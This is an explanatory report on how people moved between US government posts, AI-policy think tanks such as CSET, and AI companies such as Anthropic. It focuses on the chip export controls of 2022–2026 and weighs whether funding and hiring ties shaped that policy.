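# The revolving door between US government AI and national-security posts, research institutes and AI companies

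## The revolving door and the posts that shape AI policy

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the organisations that the office regulates, buys from or takes advice from. Americans have tried to restrict it since at least the late nineteenth century, and the usual examples come from banking, defence and medicine. The practice is newer in AI policy, where research institutes play as large a part as companies.

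The revolving door takes five forms. Some researchers move from institutes into government. The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, reports that several analysts from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, joined the Biden administration in 2021. Some officials leave for institutes. Saif Khan, one of those analysts, helped design the US controls on AI chips and now directs the Center for Technology & Statecraft. Other officials leave for companies, as Tarun Chhabra did when he went from the White House to Anthropic, a developer of AI models. People also enter government from companies and investment, and David Sacks, a technology investor, became President Trump's "AI czar" in 2025. Finally, some people hold two posts at once. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to a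 federal agency and keep that person on its staff (an IPA assignment). Some part-time advisers also keep their outside work while they serve.

These arrangements carry different risks. An official who hopes to join a company may favour it in advance, while one who comes from a company may still hold its shares. Someone with two posts answers to two employers at once. An institute seldom has a licence application before the government, but it has donors, and it has published positions to defend.

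### Who decides what

Several offices in the executive branch make most US policy on AI chips. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), in the White House, coordinate the departments by calling meetings, circulating drafts and referring disputes to more senior officials, but they do not sign regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, issues licences and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Defense, State and Energy Departments have a say in the export rules, and the Pentagon also buys AI systems. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and helps write strategy, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models.

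The department with formal authority over a decision does not always prevail. One person told The Wire China that in 2023 Commerce proposed letting the chip designer Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as one the government was about to ban. Defense, State, Energy and the White House overruled it. Three years later, Commerce was able to hold out against several other agencies. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) describes a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia's that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted the firm on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen." Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips illegally.

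Within days, responsibility for drafting had shifted. BIS issued a major rule in November 2026 with a notice that Treasury and the NSC had written it. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called that disavowal unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*. An official's title therefore does not establish how much influence they had, and a claim that someone "wrote" a policy needs evidence about that policy and that year.

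Research institutes, or think tanks, matter because of how the United States staffs its government. A new president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, and most of the previous holders leave. The parties keep no large policy staff, so institutes employ many of the experts whose party is out of office and publish plans that the next administration can adopt. By spring 2021, both CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, had proposed tighter limits on China's access to chip technology. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), itself a think tank, told The Wire China that no other outside institutions had as much influence on the question.

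The government needs outside knowledge more when it loses its own experts. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the NSC directorate that had led work on the controls, and BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who handled export policy and licences.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The first Trump administration mostly restricted named Chinese firms, above all Huawei, while the Biden administration restricted whole classes of technology. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It set a "presumption of denial" for applications, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a good reason to grant them. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models.

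Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so fell below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relied too heavily on the speed of data exchange, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped that measure and added a test of performance density (processing power divided by the chip's area), so the controls covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also added 140 firms to the Entity List.

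On 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes three tiers: eighteen partner countries needed no licences, most others faced a cap on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the scheme.

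The second Trump administration changed course more than once on chip sales to China. In spring 2025 it required a licence for the H20, but by August it had approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that sales would not delay American orders, that shipments to China would stay below half of those to US customers, and that an independent American laboratory would test the chips.

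Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 AI chips, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia stopped the shipments that month without giving a reason.

BIS released its tighter rule on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in third countries, which earlier rules largely allowed. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand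 and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A legal challenge may overturn at least part of the new rule. Another law firm, WilmerHale, points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

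### Who gains and who loses

Nvidia has the most obvious stake. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, even though its sales there almost tripled in dollars, because its sales elsewhere grew faster. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that unmet demand elsewhere would leave total revenue unchanged.

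Chip equipment makers also lost sales. The Congressional Research Service puts US equipment exports to China at $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, and hired a well-connected lobbying firm. One person who knew of their talks with officials told The Wire China that the companies had won narrow rules by being cooperative, and so kept "a ton of business in China." Cloud companies began losing business more recently. Oracle cancelled a $7 billion deal to lease computing capacity in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent after officials raised concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

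American model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in a different position because they need chips in bulk and compete with Chinese developers who need them too, including for American customers. The same report names Airbnb and Coinbase among companies that use Chinese models, which are often cheaper and easier to customise. A control that limits Chinese developers' computing power therefore probably helps American developers, and the January 2026 conditions were designed to protect American chip buyers. The size of that benefit can only be guessed, whereas Nvidia reports its Chinese revenue in its accounts. Controls can also hurt model developers. The diffusion rule would have limited where they could send the weights of their best models, and trade groups for the wider technology industry opposed it alongside the chipmakers.

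Given these interests, an official who wanted a job at Nvidia would have reason to loosen the controls, while one who wanted a job at a model developer would have reason to tighten them.

### Five ways a move could affect policy

Anne Keller, a hypothetical official, writes papers at a research institute calling for limits on chip sales to China. She then joins BIS and helps draft a rule that tightens them. Two years later, a company that develops AI models hires her to run its policy team. Five explanations fit this career, and each would leave different evidence.

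Keller may have tightened the rule as a favour to the company she hoped to join. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for AI regulation, notes that people qualified to work in an industry often have the skills and contacts to work for its regulator, and that companies may find ways to reward officials who approve their systems. If Keller traded favours, her position should have shifted towards the company's interest once talk of a job began, and the rule might contain a clause that helps this company more than its rivals. A stricter rule alone would be weak evidence of a favour, because every American developer stands to gain from it.

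Another possibility is that she had no employer in mind but made the rule complicated so that whoever had to obey it would later pay her to explain it. The signs would be exceptions and thresholds with no clear security purpose, her resistance to simpler drafts, and a later career advising firms on any side of the issue, including chip sellers. Page counts are weak evidence. Nvidia criticized the diffusion rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass", but the November 2026 rule also runs to 132 pages. CSIS's history of the revisions gives a more ordinary explanation for complexity: BIS kept adding criteria because companies kept designing chips to avoid the old ones.

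Personal access starts to matter after Keller leaves government. She knows who is drafting the next rule and which objections will worry them, and her former colleagues return her calls. She could have this access even if she did nothing wrong in office. Evidence of its influence would include meetings and messages, decisions that changed soon after them, and a decline in her usefulness once her friends left government. Cooling-off periods, which bar some contacts for a fixed time after an official leaves, are meant to limit this kind of access. But a company can get access without hiring anyone from government. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied Trump in person, and two analysts told The Wire China that Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" sounded like Nvidia's private talking points.

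People can share an outlook without making a bargain. Keller may have spent ten years among people who believe that computing power will decide which country leads in AI, and may no longer notice that this view is disputed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve an industry instead of the public, need not be corrupt, because regulators know less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives a similar warning about rules that draw on private expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. These works discuss capture by companies. Institutes could pass on an outlook in the same way, though that extends the works' argument. The evidence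 would be officials who think alike whether or not they have job offers, rely on the same few sources, and rarely listen to critics outside their circle.

If selection explains the hire, the company chose Keller because she already agreed with it, and the prospect of a job had no effect on what she did in office. She should then have published her views before any contact with the company and held them throughout, and the company should pass over equally able officials who disagree with it. Selection can still affect policy later, because the company pays one side's advocates to stay in the debate. Younger officials may also notice which opinions lead to jobs, and selection then begins to work as an incentive.

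Keller's early papers are good evidence that she did not adopt the view as a favour, since she held it before she had any power to trade on it. They are much weaker evidence about whether the institute where she wrote them shaped her outlook, because she may have acquired the view there. They provide no evidence about whom she called after she left.

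## The researchers behind the 2022 chip controls

Five people who worked on the October 2022 chip controls had studied the subject before they joined the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra came from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Chris McGuire came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body created by Congress. Critics have pointed out that one foundation paid for most of CSET's work, and that the foundation's main donor had invested in Anthropic, which favours the controls. The group's earlier papers are relevant to that criticism because they show what its members wanted before they held power, and some were written before Anthropic existed.

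### What they proposed

Khan was an intellectual property lawyer with a master's degree in physics. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), he looked for the step in chipmaking that China could least easily replace, and settled on photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the most advanced tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold the next best kind, known as immersion tools. Khan wrote that without either kind of tool, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make chips no better than the 90-nanometre generation. Leading AI chips came from the 16-nanometre generation or newer ones (smaller numbers mark newer generations). China would therefore have to import its best AI chips from the United States and its allies.

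The plan depended on the Netherlands and Japan, because no American company sold these tools. Khan wrote that equipment makers would lose revenue, at least for a time, and that some might move to countries without controls, as satellite companies had done. He added that China might retaliate. He left a full analysis of these effects to a later paper.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned the idea into a recommendation. The United States and its allies would first refuse nearly all licences to sell Chinese factories the most advanced equipment, along with some materials and software. Once China had to import advanced chips, the allies would track where the chips went and block sales for purposes such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. Otherwise they "should broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses." Continued sales were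 part of the strategy because China's dependence on a few suppliers would give them power over how it used the chips.

Khan argued that all the countries producing an item should control it together or leave it uncontrolled, and he cited analyses suggesting that broad unilateral controls would cause the US chip industry to decline. The options he listed also included controls on large purchases of cloud computing and on chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. The latter became part of the 2022 policy.

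NSCAI reached a similar position in March 2021. Its 15 members, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, agreed on their recommendations by consensus, according to its *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to presume against granting export licences for equipment that could make chips at 16 nanometres or below, including EUV and immersion lithography tools, van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. Washington already required licences for some chip technology but approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, so the proposal would have changed US practice.

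The National Security Commission on AI's aims were more modest than the policy that followed. It called for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, according to ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat*. It also said the country could compete without "severing all technology commerce", a passage Klein quoted in the South China Morning Post.

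Matheny was a member of the commission while he directed CSET, so the two bodies did not reach their conclusions independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be. Both also built on the work of the first Trump administration, which had pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. In 2020 that administration also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, against the Chinese company Huawei. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had seen a choke point in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told the same publication that the two administrations' controls on China were "a continuity of action".

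### The moves into government

The fullest account of the group's work in office is a 2026 history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which relies heavily on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Its authors thank Chhabra and McGuire for their help and acknowledge that some officials may have exaggerated their own roles. Matheny's dates and the terms of Buchanan's post come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

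| Person | Earlier post | Post in the Biden White House |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET and member of NSCAI | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, working for both the NSC and OSTP; served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow at CSET | NSC director for technology and national security |
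| Ben Buchanan | Head of CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI | Worked on AI policy, on loan from Georgetown |
| Chris McGuire | Research director of NSCAI, on loan from the State Department | OSTP, then almost three years at the NSC |

McGuire is the weakest example of the revolving door. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said he had been a civil servant for ten years, so his move from the commission to the White House was between two public jobs. Khan may have held two posts at once. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, listed him as a visiting professor while he was at the NSC, but the listing does not show who paid him.

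Several people have received credit for the controls. Former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect who secured the departments' cooperation. The news outlet Semafor called Buchanan a key architect. McGuire's biography at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that later employed him, credits him with crafting and implementing all the administration's chip controls. Such biographies tend to be generous, and several departments negotiated the rule. The evidence is strongest for Chhabra because it comes from several former colleagues. Matheny left the White House about four months before BIS issued the rule, so he could have influenced its preparation but not its final form.

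### From equipment controls to a chip ban

The group had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics staff, identified the parts of the supply chain that China could not easily replace and the laws that would let the government restrict them. Cabinet-level officials approved a strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready by the end of that year. According to The Wire China, a "critical extension" of the plan added AI chips themselves and sales by foreign companies.

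The October 2022 rule was much stricter on chips than Khan's proposal. He would have let Chinese companies keep buying chips for civilian use, but the rule's presumption of denial applied regardless of the intended use.

The White House also went ahead without its allies. It had been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for months, but both were reluctant. Estevez said the United States was willing to act alone "as a down payment" while talks continued. In January 2023 the two governments agreed to follow, which suggests Khan had been too pessimistic about moving first. However, their controls never went as far as Washington wanted.

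The rule did less on lithography than Khan had proposed. Khan and NSCAI had both asked for controls on immersion lithography tools. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and its main customer, Huawei, have kept acquiring those tools through a gap in the 2022 controls, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

Officials gave several reasons for extending the controls to chips. NSC staff assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so that a small early restriction would have large effects later. They also expected that China could combine many older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, which made a two-generation lead look inadequate. Sullivan announced the new standard in September 2022, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was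 catching up. Estevez, a former defence official, told The Wire China that giving an adversary the best chips was like telling it how to build better radar. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to go into full production.

The Treasury Department objected most strongly. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and thought its dependence would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. If China lost access to the chips, it would have more reason to build its own industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo held a similar view, and the US Trade Representative also sided with Treasury. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC, according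 to the Carnegie Endowment.

Like Treasury, Khan had wanted China to keep buying American chips, but only if the allies stopped it from getting the equipment to make its own. Biden's advisers argued against keeping China dependent on American chips, saying that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign technology and that sales in the meantime would help the Chinese military develop AI. Khan came to support strict limits on chips. In 2025 he told The Wire China that selling China unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip, would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy."

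Companies that sold chips also fought the controls. One NSC official told the Carnegie Endowment that Nvidia's lobbying was a "scorched-earth campaign". According to the Carnegie history, equipment makers were generally more supportive because they had less business in China. That account is hard to reconcile with their later complaints about the rules, or with the 30 percent of revenue that Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, earned in China according to Khan's 2019 brief.

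Biden sided with the NSC. He had asked his staff to keep the controls narrow, but told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China, according to The Wire China. Lobbying and the debate between departments had delayed a decision for months. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. Former officials said this had made it easier to act, although the controls were already well advanced. The government told Nvidia about the new licence requirement later that month. BIS published the full rule in October, even though Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, had been one of the sceptics.

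The CSET and NSCAI alumni drove the policy from inside the NSC, but they needed Sullivan's support, allies in three departments and a decision from the president to get it adopted.

### How Georgetown lent Buchanan to the White House

Buchanan entered government through an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment. Under the IPA, a federal agency chooses the person it wants, then makes a written agreement with that person's employer. The employee keeps the benefits of the old job and can return to it when the assignment ends. Matheny, who had moved to the White House, chose Buchanan, who had worked for him at CSET. Buchanan has described his time in the White House as leave from his professorship.

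The two sides also agree that taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Under other assignments, the employer pays some or all of the cost, so a donor to that employer may in effect be paying for a federal official.

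These arrangements are hard for outsiders to trace. Agencies do not have to report them to the federal Office of Personnel Management, as Senator Ted Cruz noted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The Examiner published the terms of Buchanan's assignment in April 2026, more than a year after the Biden administration ended.

### CSET's main donor

Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded the launch of CSET in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. The foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it made the grant because it thought governments would soon face important decisions about AI and would need good advice. It also trusted Matheny,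 who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It listed preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's goals.

The Washington Examiner puts the foundation's support for CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's own notices add up to $101.92 million, made up of the first grant, $8 million awarded in January 2021 and $38.92 million awarded in August 2021. The last award covered three years, so CSET did not receive the full amount by 2021.

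CSET had other donors too. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million for the project on cybersecurity and AI that Buchanan led, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. CSET, which employed him, still depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. The Washington Examiner reports that his stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Some critics see a conflict in the whole arrangement, because Moskovitz funded a research centre whose staff wrote export controls, and Anthropic later argued for keeping those controls.

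Buchanan rejects the charge. He told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He said that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that Trump had also used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated policy.

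The Examiner's account is confusing where it says that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls and that the administration eventually rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". The administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule that year, but the 2022 controls, which Buchanan had worked on, remained in force.

### Fellows and the Cruz letters

In October 2023, well before the Examiner's story, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune and described the foundation as having ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Horizon Institute, a non-profit that places such fellows, says that its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals and that it does not screen applicants for ideology, according to the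 Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even so, a donor that pays for fellowships in one field increases the number of people in government who specialise in it, and may therefore affect which problems get attention.

In the fellowships that Politico described, the foundation's money paid people while they worked on policy, whereas under Buchanan's assignment the government reimbursed the university.

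Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue in July 2024. He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The White House had announced that agencies had completed all the actions then due under Biden's AI executive order of October 2023, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that outside organisations had supplied the rest of the staff. He asked Commerce for the names and duties of everyone working there on an IPA assignment or under a similar programme, and for copies of their agreements. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on the inquiry a week later.

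Cruz's letter to Commerce is about the executive order Biden signed a year after the chip rule, not the rule itself. Cruz relied on a New York Post article for his most serious allegation, that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the NSC and in the Defense and Commerce Departments. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from within, which goes further than his evidence about Moskovitz, an investor giving money through a foundation. His complaint about secrecy had a firmer basis, because agencies did not have to report the assignments and Commerce had not answered his staff's earlier questions.

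### What the dates can settle

Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, and Khan published his plan for lithography controls that December. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so Khan cannot have written the plan to help the company, and Moskovitz cannot have funded CSET to protect his later investment in it. NSCAI also did most of its work before Anthropic existed, starting in 2019 and delivering its final report within weeks of the company's founding.

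The dates do not rule out a conflict of interest over the chip ban in the same way. In January 2021 Khan still wanted the allies to permit civilian sales. Officials extended the plan to AI chips after the group had entered the White House, and Moskovitz probably already had his stake by then. The group's earlier papers therefore do not explain the chip ban, which is the part of the policy that most directly limits Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

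Other evidence makes it unlikely that the controls were a favour to Anthropic. The Defense, State and Energy departments also wanted strict controls, and none of them depended on CSET's donor. Officials had military and technical reasons for the change. The ban also helped every American developer of advanced AI, so it was a poor way to reward one new company. The Examiner's documents show how Buchanan was hired and paid, but the newspaper does not report that Moskovitz, the foundation or Anthropic asked him for anything.

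The foundation's published views also fit badly with the policy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the risks of AI much worse, for example by encouraging an arms race. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to premature regulation. Three years later, former CSET staff helped write a rule intended to give the United States the largest possible lead. That rule was a strange result if the foundation had hoped to dictate policy, although its private views may have differed from its public ones or changed over time.

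The funding helps explain why these people were available. By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, an output few new think tanks could afford. When an administration wanted people who understood chip supply chains, CSET could supply several who already knew one another and had worked from the same research. CSET publicly announced that former employees were working at the NSC and OSTP, and that current staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. It described its enlarged grant as a vote of confidence in its work and its "policy outcomes".

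In 2019 the foundation said it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, and five months later the foundation gave CSET another $38.92 million. That suggests it was content to see its grantees enter government, which had been one of the grant's aims from the start, but it does not show that the foundation told them what to do there.

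The AI companies' part in the chip ban is less clear. When NSC staff assessed the risks of selling chips to China, they used "informal channels to leading frontier AI labs", according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Carnegie history does not name the companies or describe their advice. The companies may only have explained how much computing power their models needed, or they may have argued for a ban that would hold back their Chinese competitors. Records of those conversations would be better evidence of company influence in 2022 than CSET's grants are.

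## Tarun Chhabra's move from the White House to Anthropic

Tarun Chhabra coordinated the Biden administration's technology policy towards China, then joined Anthropic, an AI developer with Chinese competitors. He helped design the 2022 chip controls, and he now argues for stricter ones on behalf of a company that would gain from them. He and Anthropic had both taken positions on China before the move, so readers can check whether either changed position afterwards.

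### From Brookings to Anthropic

Chhabra is a lawyer who wrote speeches for a secretary of defense and worked on strategic planning at the NSC. He later directed the Project on International Order and Strategy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and was a senior fellow at CSET. In January 2021 he became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, then rose to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator in the same area. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he led work on export controls, investment restrictions and data security until 2025, and ran the related diplomacy with allies.

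Chhabra joined Anthropic within about four months of leaving office. The Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025, and on 30 May Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Trump's White House staff had complained about the hire. Chhabra became the company's head of national security policy. He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

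Organisations introduce Chhabra in different ways because he has posts at both Anthropic and the Hoover Institution. His Senate statement of December 2025 lists Anthropic first, but the Hoover Institution presented the same testimony as that of a "Hoover Institution fellow". USCC's *Tarun Chhabra*, a witness biography from a commission that advises Congress on China, lists only the Hoover post in its heading and mentions Anthropic in the text below. Nobody hid the company job, but a reader who stopped at the heading could have taken him for an independent scholar.

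Anthropic hired other Biden officials at about the same time. Elizabeth Kelly joined the staff and Ben Buchanan became an adviser, according to Albergotti, who also named two employees who had worked for Republicans. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had spent months looking for a head of government relations and was close to hiring a Republican in June 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Obama aide, as head of global affairs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had been president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the fullest history of Chhabra's work in office, until that July.

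### What he told the Senate

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his written statement to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December, Chhabra called access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

He reached this conclusion by comparing the two countries' resources. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and factories were making perhaps a hundred times as many of them. For the chip comparison, Chhabra cited testimony by two Trump appointees, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Washington can also restrict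 China's access to chips, while it has little influence over China's power stations or universities.

Chhabra's argument for chip export controls depends on AI advancing quickly. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said there was almost no chance of stopping China from building its own chip industry. He thought controls could only delay it, but that the delay was valuable because he expected AI to gain "transformative capabilities" within three years. If AI takes much longer than that to become decisive, China may have good chips of its own by then, and American companies will have given up sales for a smaller advantage. Anthropic publishes similar forecasts and has a commercial interest in investors and customers believing them.

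Chhabra's first recommendation was to keep strict controls on chips. He praised the Trump administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest generation, and urged it not to sell chips that came close to them, such as the H200. Selling those, he said, could come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

This would help Anthropic by limiting its Chinese competitors' computing power, and it could also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) told the Commerce Department that a chip shortage was holding back American developers and would probably continue. Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips, so extra Nvidia chips would matter less to it than to a developer that used only Nvidia's.

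Chhabra wanted allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and apply more of them to all of China. He also proposed cutting Chinese factories off from allied components and repairs, and stopping American factories from using Chinese tools. Anthropic and every other American developer would benefit more slowly from these measures, because they would limit how many chips China could make for itself. Equipment makers would bear most of the immediate cost, although Chhabra told ChinaTalk that controls on components would also protect their lead over Chinese rivals.

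The proposal on remote access would help Anthropic most against its American competitors. Chhabra wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad or using American models through foreign subsidiaries. He asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access to the best American models for all companies headquartered in China. Anthropic had already turned such customers away, and believed it was the only leading developer to have done so. A general rule would therefore cost it little more, while its competitors would lose business.

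Such a rule would also make it harder to copy Anthropic's models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another company's. Chhabra said Chinese developers used distillation to "freeload" on American research and make up for their shortage of chips.

Finally, he proposed that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI". Governments would start by urging developers to test their models before release and publish the results. Anthropic already did both, so it would have had little to change. Chhabra was open about the commercial effect he expected, a stronger preference among allied countries for "transparent American AI models".

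He also urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use models from all the leading American developers. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract at the time and stood to sell more. Its relationship with the Pentagon broke down in 2026 over military uses and domestic surveillance, and in September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### His criticism of the Biden administration

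Chhabra told the senators that "we believe" the Biden administration "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough" to keep America's lead in AI. He said its work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had not gone far or fast enough to stop China from stockpiling equipment. He did not mention in the written statement that he had led much of that diplomacy. He defended the 2022 controls, which he said had meaningfully constrained China's AI development.

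He may not have changed his mind. Three months earlier he had told ChinaTalk that "of course" his team could have done more and faster, but that officials had to weigh security against industry's interests. Treasury and Commerce had resisted in 2022, so he had probably wanted to go further than the administration would.

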